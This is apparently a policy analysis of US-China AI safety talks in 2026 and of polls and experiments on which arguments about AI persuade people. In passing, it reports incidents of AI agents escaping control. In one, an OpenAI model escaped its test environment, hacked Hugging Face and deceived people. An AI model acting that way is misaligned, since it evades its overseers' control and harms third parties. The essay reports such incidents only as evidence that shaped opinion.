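Chinese scholars have made a similar complaint under their own names. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter, summarises what several of them published around the Beijing summit in May 2026. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argued that talk of an AI race increases mistrust and weakens the incentives for safety. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned against using AI security as "an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as threats.

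There is better evidence that the race argument has damaged the Americans who make it. In September 2026 Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown. China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's company, Anthropic, had spent years lobbying to deny China chips, so Chinese listeners had an obvious reason to see a slowdown as another way to hold them back. China might have refused anyway, because a country that is behind has little to gain from a slowdown that would keep it there.

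The distrust goes beyond officials. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, that spread widely that month. Liu expects AI to match his own work within a year and writes that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He means a race between companies, any of which would carry on without him. But he also says that he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and that everyone should have open and cheap access to it.

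That view conflicts with the limit some safety advocates want on openly releasing very capable models. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers promote open models partly on safety grounds, because security teams can inspect and adapt them for defence.

Chan uses climate change to explain what might persuade Beijing. China resisted binding limits on emissions for years, and some Chinese commentators called Western concern a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold the country back. Then twelve government agencies spent four years studying how a warmer climate would affect China. Their 2006 report found that worsening droughts and floods already threatened China's food supply. By 2011 clean technology was central to the country's five-year plan, and talk of a conspiracy had stopped, possibly in part because of censorship.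 Chan concludes that AI safety has to become a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand.

The parallel with climate policy is useful, but it makes the prospects for AI look better than they are. Loss of control is still largely a forecast, unlike droughts, which can be measured. Climate policy also gave China solar panels, batteries and electric cars to sell, while a pause in training would give it nothing to export.

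Chinese experts respond to evidence from abroad. During the May summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, published an essay that cited Anthropic's Mythos model. The essay warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Mythos also changed minds in the White House, and people in both capitals could be impressed by it without accepting Anthropic's views on China.

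Chinese complaints suggest that export controls on hardware do more harm than American speeches. Qing Yuan names the controls among the things that have destroyed trust between the great powers and made it hard to cooperate on military AI or assess risks jointly. By Singer's account, the Americans brought technical experts to the 2024 talks in Geneva to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy officials who wanted the controls lifted. Softer American language would not have met that demand.

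### The talks of 2026

After Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start their first official dialogue on AI in two years. Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. China's announcement gave no agenda. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had earlier spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off.

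Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that in the meantime a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt at containment. Thorbecke argued that the governments should keep AI risk separate from their economic disputes. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) then reported that Washington was open to discussing "shared risks". The two sides discussed AI later that week during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

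Xi visited Washington a few days later. The two governments agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" as the term for AI in general (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

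Neither government agreed to slow down. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. As Lee describes it, the odd result was that an American president sided with Beijing against the American executives asking for restraint.

The third meeting of the year took place in Shenzhen in November. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes a speech from the week before, in which Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This was an advance on May, when he had spoken only of keeping models from outsiders, because the same tests can be used to look for signs of loss of control.

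At the summit, Trump opposed global rules on AI and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails". Bessent gave the example that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

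The military principle covers far more decisions than the 2024 agreement on nuclear launches, but it is much vaguer. An officer who approves a computer's list of a hundred targets in two minutes would still count as involved in the decision. The alert channel may matter more. Xiao has warned that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A call from the other side could prevent that, but only if that side is willing to admit the accident.

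In May, Mark Beall asked for one sentence about shared risk and an official on each side to follow it up. The two governments have since gone further. It is hard to say whether American leverage, Mythos, the summer's escaped agents or Xi's own concern about control was responsible. Washington also tightened its chip controls in November, so the talks can't show whether words alone reduce the rivalry.

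### Safety in parallel

Americans who favour working with China can suffer politically for it at home. Critics attacked Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on AI with Chinese scientists in April 2026. Beall's support for export controls probably made his talks with Communist Party advisers easier to defend. Sanders attracts attacks whatever he does, so other politicians might fare differently. But a senator with less secure support might decide not to invite Chinese scientists, and Congress would then hear about China's intentions mostly from Americans.

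Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", a form of engagement that takes less political courage. Each government would make its own AI safer because its own national security requires it, whatever the other does. The two would not promise to take the same steps, and a binding agreement would be a bonus.

They would still talk, for two reasons. The first is to help each other improve safety, for instance by comparing ways to test whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade its operator. Some of this knowledge would also help a developer build a more capable model. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. If a subject was too sensitive, the experts could discuss their general approach to testing and leave out the methods.

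The second reason is to stop each side from assuming the worst. American officials could not just take a Chinese official's word that Beijing took a risk seriously, but Sheehan thinks a long technical conversation usually shows whether the other side has thought hard about a problem. The Americans would gain confidence in what the Chinese understand without having to trust their intentions. This is a modest version of the reassurance that Katzke and Futerman think could keep two countries out of a race.

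Like Singer, Sheehan rules out offering China concessions on chips in exchange for safety precautions. He argues that a government that takes precautions only to get something in return will carry them out badly, and that the United States should walk away if concessions on chips are all that China wants. He also thinks Americans could learn from Chinese regulators, who have added rules on companion chatbots to their testing system and begun to develop safeguards for AI agents.

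His approach frames AI risk as a security problem without presenting it as a race. It relies only on officials in Washington and Beijing caring about their own countries, which they already do. It also suits Chinese advisers, who could recommend a test because China needs it, without having to defend it as a favour to the Americans.

Self-interest won't lead countries to take every worthwhile precaution, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precaution costs a country 6 and prevents harm worth 10. If 8 of the 10 would fall on that country, it gains 2 by acting alone. If the harm would be split evenly between two countries, it loses 1. But if both countries took the precaution, each would spend 6, avoid 5 in harm from its own precaution and 5 from the other's, and be 4 better off. Precautions against cross-border cyberattacks may often be like this, and if each country acted only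 in its own interest, too many attacks would go unprevented.

A government that believes AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to be careful with its own systems. But careful work in Shanghai can't protect China from an accident in San Francisco. If either government came to think the other was about to lose control of its AI, it would want limits on the other's project, which parallel action doesn't provide. Sheehan accepts that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly.

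## What experiments and polls show about which arguments persuade

A government's decision rarely shows which argument led to it. An experiment can separate the arguments by giving people different messages at random and comparing what they do next. Researchers have run a handful of these experiments on AI, nearly all with members of the public. The main exception used state legislators, and neither group sets national policy.

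### Emails to state legislators

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Purdue University political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested how more than 7,300 state legislative offices responded to emails about AI policy. They sent the emails in late 2021 with a nonpartisan think tank, and invited the legislators to a webinar.

The emails came in six versions. Each contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background about the think tank, and each stressed either technological competition or ethics. A legislator might read about growing rivalry between the United States and China, or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

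Compared with the background-only emails, stories raised engagement by 34 percent and expert information by 28 percent. These are relative increases, not percentage-point increases. An office counted as engaged if it clicked a link to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

The ethical frame did as well as the competitive one, and Schiff and Schiff report that this held regardless of party. This result doesn't fit well with Marc Andreessen's account of policymakers who turn against regulation once he mentions China, although he was describing private conversations in Washington.

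The experiment mostly didn't test the security frame, because the competitive emails mixed economics with rivalry between countries and didn't present AI as a threat to national survival. Of the things advocates want from governments, Schiff and Schiff measured only attention. A click takes an aide a few seconds, whereas a legislator who votes for a testing law can lose donors.

Their results may also be out of date. They ran the experiment a year before ChatGPT, and legislators in states without AI laws were more likely to respond, presumably because the subject was new to them. Party may matter more now, too. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) note that early AI policymaking looked bipartisan. They use a survey of 129 state legislators and debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to identify four things that could make it partisan.

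### Whom Congress follows

Nobody has run a similar experiment on Congress, and the nearest substitute is a study of tweets. For *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Daniel Schiff (2024) collected 4.9 million public tweets tagged #AI from 2017 to 2019 and the 1,477 tweets about AI that members of Congress posted in those years. He used keywords to identify three frames in the tweets: innovation, ethics and competition with other countries. He then checked whether members of Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did.

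When public messages rose by one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary swing, members of Congress posted about 22 percent more than usual that week. For messages about innovation, the increase was 20 percent. Schiff found no reliable link for ethics or competition, yet over the three years both grew from almost nothing, ethics to about half of members' AI messages and competition to about a quarter.

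Schiff suggests that members may listen to military and foreign-policy experts on competition and give little attention to the public. That would fit the chip controls, which came from a commission, a think tank and a few officials when few voters had an opinion on chips.

However, a 22 percent increase is only one and a half extra messages a week from all of Congress. Members typically posted less than one message a week about competition, which is too few to show much of a pattern. People who tag their posts #AI also don't represent the general public, and a big news story could have prompted both groups to post.

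### Three messages about an arms race

The experiment that comes closest to testing the race argument is from a survey of 2,000 American adults that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published with GovAI (2019). Everyone first read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. A quarter of them read nothing more. The others read one of three messages:

- the government should invest much more to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a leaked White House memo;
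- an arms race could end in a catastrophic accident involving cyber and nuclear weapons, with a warning from Elon Musk about World War Three;
- the same warning about accidents, but with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation or could serve the good of the world.

Participants then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. They also said whether the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The table uses the full results in GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*. The remaining participants were neutral or didn't know.

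| Message | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Risk of war | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the message about the risk of war had a clear effect. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that this message reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, which sounds large next to a drop from 49 to 46 percent.

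The 27 percent drop looks large because of how the answers were scored. Zhang and Dafoe scored each answer from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement, and assigned the overall average to people who said they didn't know. The mean fell from about 0.61 to 0.45. If they had scored the same answers from 1 to 5, it would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, or by less than 5 percent. A sixth of a point on a five-point scale is a small effect. By comparison, Kahneman and Tversky's two descriptions of the same disease programme changed the share choosing it by 50 percentage points.

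The war message's apparent effect may be due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe made six comparisons, testing three messages on two questions. Even if no message had any effect, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual test of significance. It is also odd that the war message worked and the common humanity message didn't, because they differ only in the quotation. Perhaps the quotation about World War Three frightened people more than Hawking's did, or perhaps the hopeful ending of Hawking's reassured them.

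The message about staying ahead didn't raise support for military investment, which was, if anything, slightly lower among people who read it. But everyone in the experiment, including the people who got no further message, had already read about an arms race, so any effect of that language may have occurred before the comparison began. The experiment therefore can't show whether describing AI as a race makes people want to race.

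Participants also didn't see arming and cooperating as opposites. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* shows that the correlation between their answers to the two questions was close to zero in every group. The most negative correlation, −0.12, was among those who had read about the risk of war. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone warning about an arms race has to explain that more military investment may make cooperation harder.

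### Choosing between sets of rules

A newer and much larger experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), tested which kinds of rules people want. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents saw two packages of rules side by side and picked one, a method called a conjoint experiment.

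Each package aimed at either innovation or safety, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked at either the national or the international level. A computer combined these features at random, so safety appeared about as often with national rules as with international ones. This let the researchers measure the appeal of safety separately from that of the other features.

People picked a package with safety about 56 percent of the time and one with innovation about 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. Their preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. Political ideology made no difference to the choices.

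The two countries that matter most for the race argument differed from the others. Chinese participants preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones. Americans also had one of the strongest preferences for safety, while the preference in China was too small to distinguish from chance.

Lundgren and Tallberg asked participants about AI at work, in policing and in war, and gave a balanced account of benefits and risks for each. Support for international rules was strongest for war, whereas critics of the security frame expect it to favour national responses. This is only a hint that the critics are wrong, because the participants read about AI on the battlefield and not about a Chinese threat.

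Officials may not share the public's priorities. Most people who write AI policy have high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs, and people in that group favoured safety less strongly than everyone else did.

### What a speech about jobs does

One large experiment has tested arguments about jobs. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read one of three statements about automation and AI by an imaginary politician, while a control group read nothing. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined the two.

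Among people given no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. These effects are modest but reliable.

Participants could also say whether they would sign a Change.org petition, and follow a link to sign it. In the control group, 45 percent said they would. The share was about 3 points lower among people who had read the optimistic or balanced statement, and Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation overall. Only around 3 percent of all participants signed. Advocates who warn about jobs can expect more people to agree that the government should act, but this study gives them little reason to expect more people to take action themselves.

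All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and spending on education. Some of the effect that advocates credit to their arguments may come simply from getting people to think about AI and the economy.

The experiment took place before the big fights over data centres, in which many people did mobilise, mostly over local costs. It also dealt only with the economy, so it did not test whether worry about jobs carries over to worry about loss of control, as advocates who begin with jobs are counting on it to do.

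### Do Americans want to beat China or be careful?

Poll results seem to conflict. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent chose 6 or higher and 37 percent chose 10, the score for "critical to U.S. national interest". RAND concluded that the public sees AI as a contest the country must win.

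Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent of the 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 called American leadership extremely or very important, and another 34 percent called it somewhat important. The total of 77 percent is close to RAND's 72 percent and to the 79 percent that the polling firm Gallup found in 2025. Pew's report suggests weaker support than the other polls, but much of the apparent disagreement comes from which answers each organisation counted in its headline.

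None of those questions included a trade-off. When Gallup included one, most people preferred to keep rules for safety and security even if AI developed more slowly. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters Change Research polled in April 2026 wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, though by a smaller margin than among Democrats. A year earlier, Change Research had also found majorities for keeping the American lead and for slowing China down.

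These answers are compatible. Seventy-seven percent of people think the lead matters, and just over half would risk it for stricter rules. If the two polls had questioned the same people, at least 27 percent would have to hold both views. A senator could truthfully say either that voters want to beat China or that they want AI companies under control.

One poll found the opposite. Public First, a research company, asked Americans, probably in 2023, to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if countries like China took the lead. Respondents chose the frontier by 43 percent to 35. People may have become more worried about AI since then. The wording could also explain the difference, since "responsible development" is vaguer than stricter rules, and few people want to give up being at the frontier.

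| Polling organisation | What people had to weigh | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAND, 2025 | US leadership, with no cost | 72% rate it 6 or more out of 10 |
| Pew, June 2026 | US leadership, with no cost | 43% extremely or very important, 34% somewhat |
| Gallup, 2025 | Safety rules against faster development | Most prefer the rules |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules against possibly losing the lead | Majority prefer the rules |
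| Public First, probably 2023 | Staying at the frontier against responsible development | 43% to 35% for the frontier |

The race argument has a natural audience among Republicans and older Americans. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. Among people aged 65 and over the figure was 56 percent, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. But the argument usually assumes that the United States is ahead in AI, and only 12 percent of Americans think it is, while 36 percent think China is ahead. A warning that safety rules will make America lose its lead may mean little to people who think the lead has already gone.

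### How wording and sponsors shape the answers

Organisations that pay for polls usually have a view about AI, and their results tend to support it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, found that nearly three-quarters of adults support slow, heavily regulated development (Future of Life Institute, 2025). *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey that found strong support for guardrails and for protecting copyright. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations worried about AI, paid for that survey.

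Neither sponsor had to make anything up, because a sponsor chooses the question and the alternatives people can pick. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that survey results on AI depend heavily on such choices.

Support in polls for banning a data centre can depend on the alternative offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI safety measures, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June and published several versions of the same questions. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI rules, 57 percent wanted the ban. When the alternative was a data centre with safety and job protections, only 38 percent did, although the ban was worded identically. Someone who quoted only one of these figures could make the public look eager for a moratorium or doubtful about one.

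The institute's most quotable result has a similar weakness. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards by 78 percent to 8 over no regulation, an option that required nothing of developers and left users responsible for any illegal activity. Few politicians defend exactly that position. More than four in five voters also agreed with each of three statements about keeping AI under control, but people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements on any subject.

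The same survey found more support for testing framed around safety than around national security. Mandatory safety testing before release had 71 percent support, while federal national-security testing of the most capable models had 59 percent, the lowest of any kind of oversight in the survey. The safety version had 72 percent support among both Democrats and Republicans, while the security version had 56 percent among Democrats and 65 percent among Republicans.

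The word "security" apparently put off Democrats without winning over any Republicans. If so, advocates who use it to reach conservatives lose support, at least among voters. But the two questions differed in other ways. One proposal was explicitly mandatory and applied before release, and some people may have read "national-security testing" as a bigger role for the intelligence agencies. A proper test would change only the word and assign the versions at random.

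### From present harms to future ones

Advocates have also tested whole arguments. The most detailed results come from the research firm Engagious, which held focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each passage. Engagious's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a sequence that worked with all four groups.

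The script began with harms people already recognised, such as lost jobs, data centres, damage to children and loss of privacy. It then described a recent accident before moving on to future catastrophes, including AI acting on its own. It ended with specific measures, among them government tests, a shutdown switch and stronger export controls.

In July the script had asked people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of an accident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face (a site where developers share AI models), deceiving people in the process. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The story made catastrophe sound plausible to participants,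 when in July it had sounded like science fiction.

Part of the problem may be that few people want to hear warnings about AI from the companies selling it. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, Americans trusted university researchers and the US military more than technology companies to develop AI in the public interest, and trusted the civilian government least of the four. That gives some support to advocates who look for military messengers, regardless of what those messengers say about China.

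In the focus groups, conservatives worried more than liberals about other countries getting American chips, and some conservative men asked what would bind China if the United States regulated itself. Concern about China led most of these men to favour a binding international agreement rather than a race.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment with thousands of people, because focus groups are small and there was no comparison group. The firm also changed other parts of the script in August, for instance by admitting that the risks sound like a Hollywood film. Still, the finding fits what happened in Washington, where officials who had ignored years of warnings responded to Mythos and to the summer's escaped agents.

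In the July groups, people supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An advocate who wants only government tests and incident reports may therefore not need the sequence, or any mention of extinction. The longer argument would matter more for something costly, such as halting a training run, but the firm didn't test that.

Talking plainly about extinction can also persuade people, at least in a sympathetic audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk* surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continues unimpeded, rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent after it (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)). People who knew least about the subject changed their minds most. But an audience that starts at 50 percent is far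 from typical, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

### The experiment nobody has run

These experiments and polls don't show whether framing AI risk as a security issue changes what national officials do. The best field experiment measured only whether legislators clicked on links, and the largest studies surveyed the public. Almost every claim about persuading Washington is based on memoirs, interviews and the timing of events.

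Researchers could partly test which arguments persuade congressional offices. They would need an organisation that sincerely holds several arguments for the same measure, such as compulsory testing of frontier models for signs of loss of control. It would send every office the same two-page briefing with one of four openings. The first would be about China gaining the lead, the second about terrorists and hackers, the third about jobs, and the fourth would say plainly that developers might lose control of their systems. Advocates call both of the first two national security, but China needs a separate opening from terrorists and hackers because the two suggest different remedies.

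The most informative result would be which follow-up meetings the offices requested. Each briefing could offer a meeting on any of five subjects: export controls, testing for misuse, testing for loss of control, support for workers, or limits on training. If the opening about China led to more meetings but nearly all of them were about export controls, critics of the security frame would have good evidence that it wins attention for the wrong measure. If the offices that heard that opening asked about loss of control as often as the others did, defenders of the frame could cite that result in response.

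A month later, half the offices in each group could receive the usual reply that safety rules would hand the lead to China. That would show which opening argument still persuades offices after they hear the opposing one. The researchers could then track bills, amendments and questions at hearings for a year. They could publish their plan before starting so that they couldn't report only the favourable results afterwards.

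The main obstacle is sample size. Congress has 535 voting members, so each opening would go to about 134 offices. If 30 percent of offices normally accepted a meeting, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 16 percentage points between two openings, far larger than the effects of messages in earlier experiments. With 7,300 state legislators, it could detect a difference of about 4 points. Researchers could therefore run the full version in the states and use Congress to look for large effects. *Which information do politicians pay attention to* reports a similar field experiment on more than 6,000 candidates for Danish local councils.

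Offices also talk to each other, which would blur the comparison, and members often co-sponsor a bill because a friend did. The executive branch is even harder to study, because only a few people decide what a president signs, and researchers can't randomly assign which of them hear from an adviser like David Sacks. The best available method might be a simulated crisis with former officials, in which a company reports that it no longer trusts its own model. Half the teams would get a briefing that opens with China's progress, the other half would get one that doesn't, and the researchers would record how many in each half told the company to stop.
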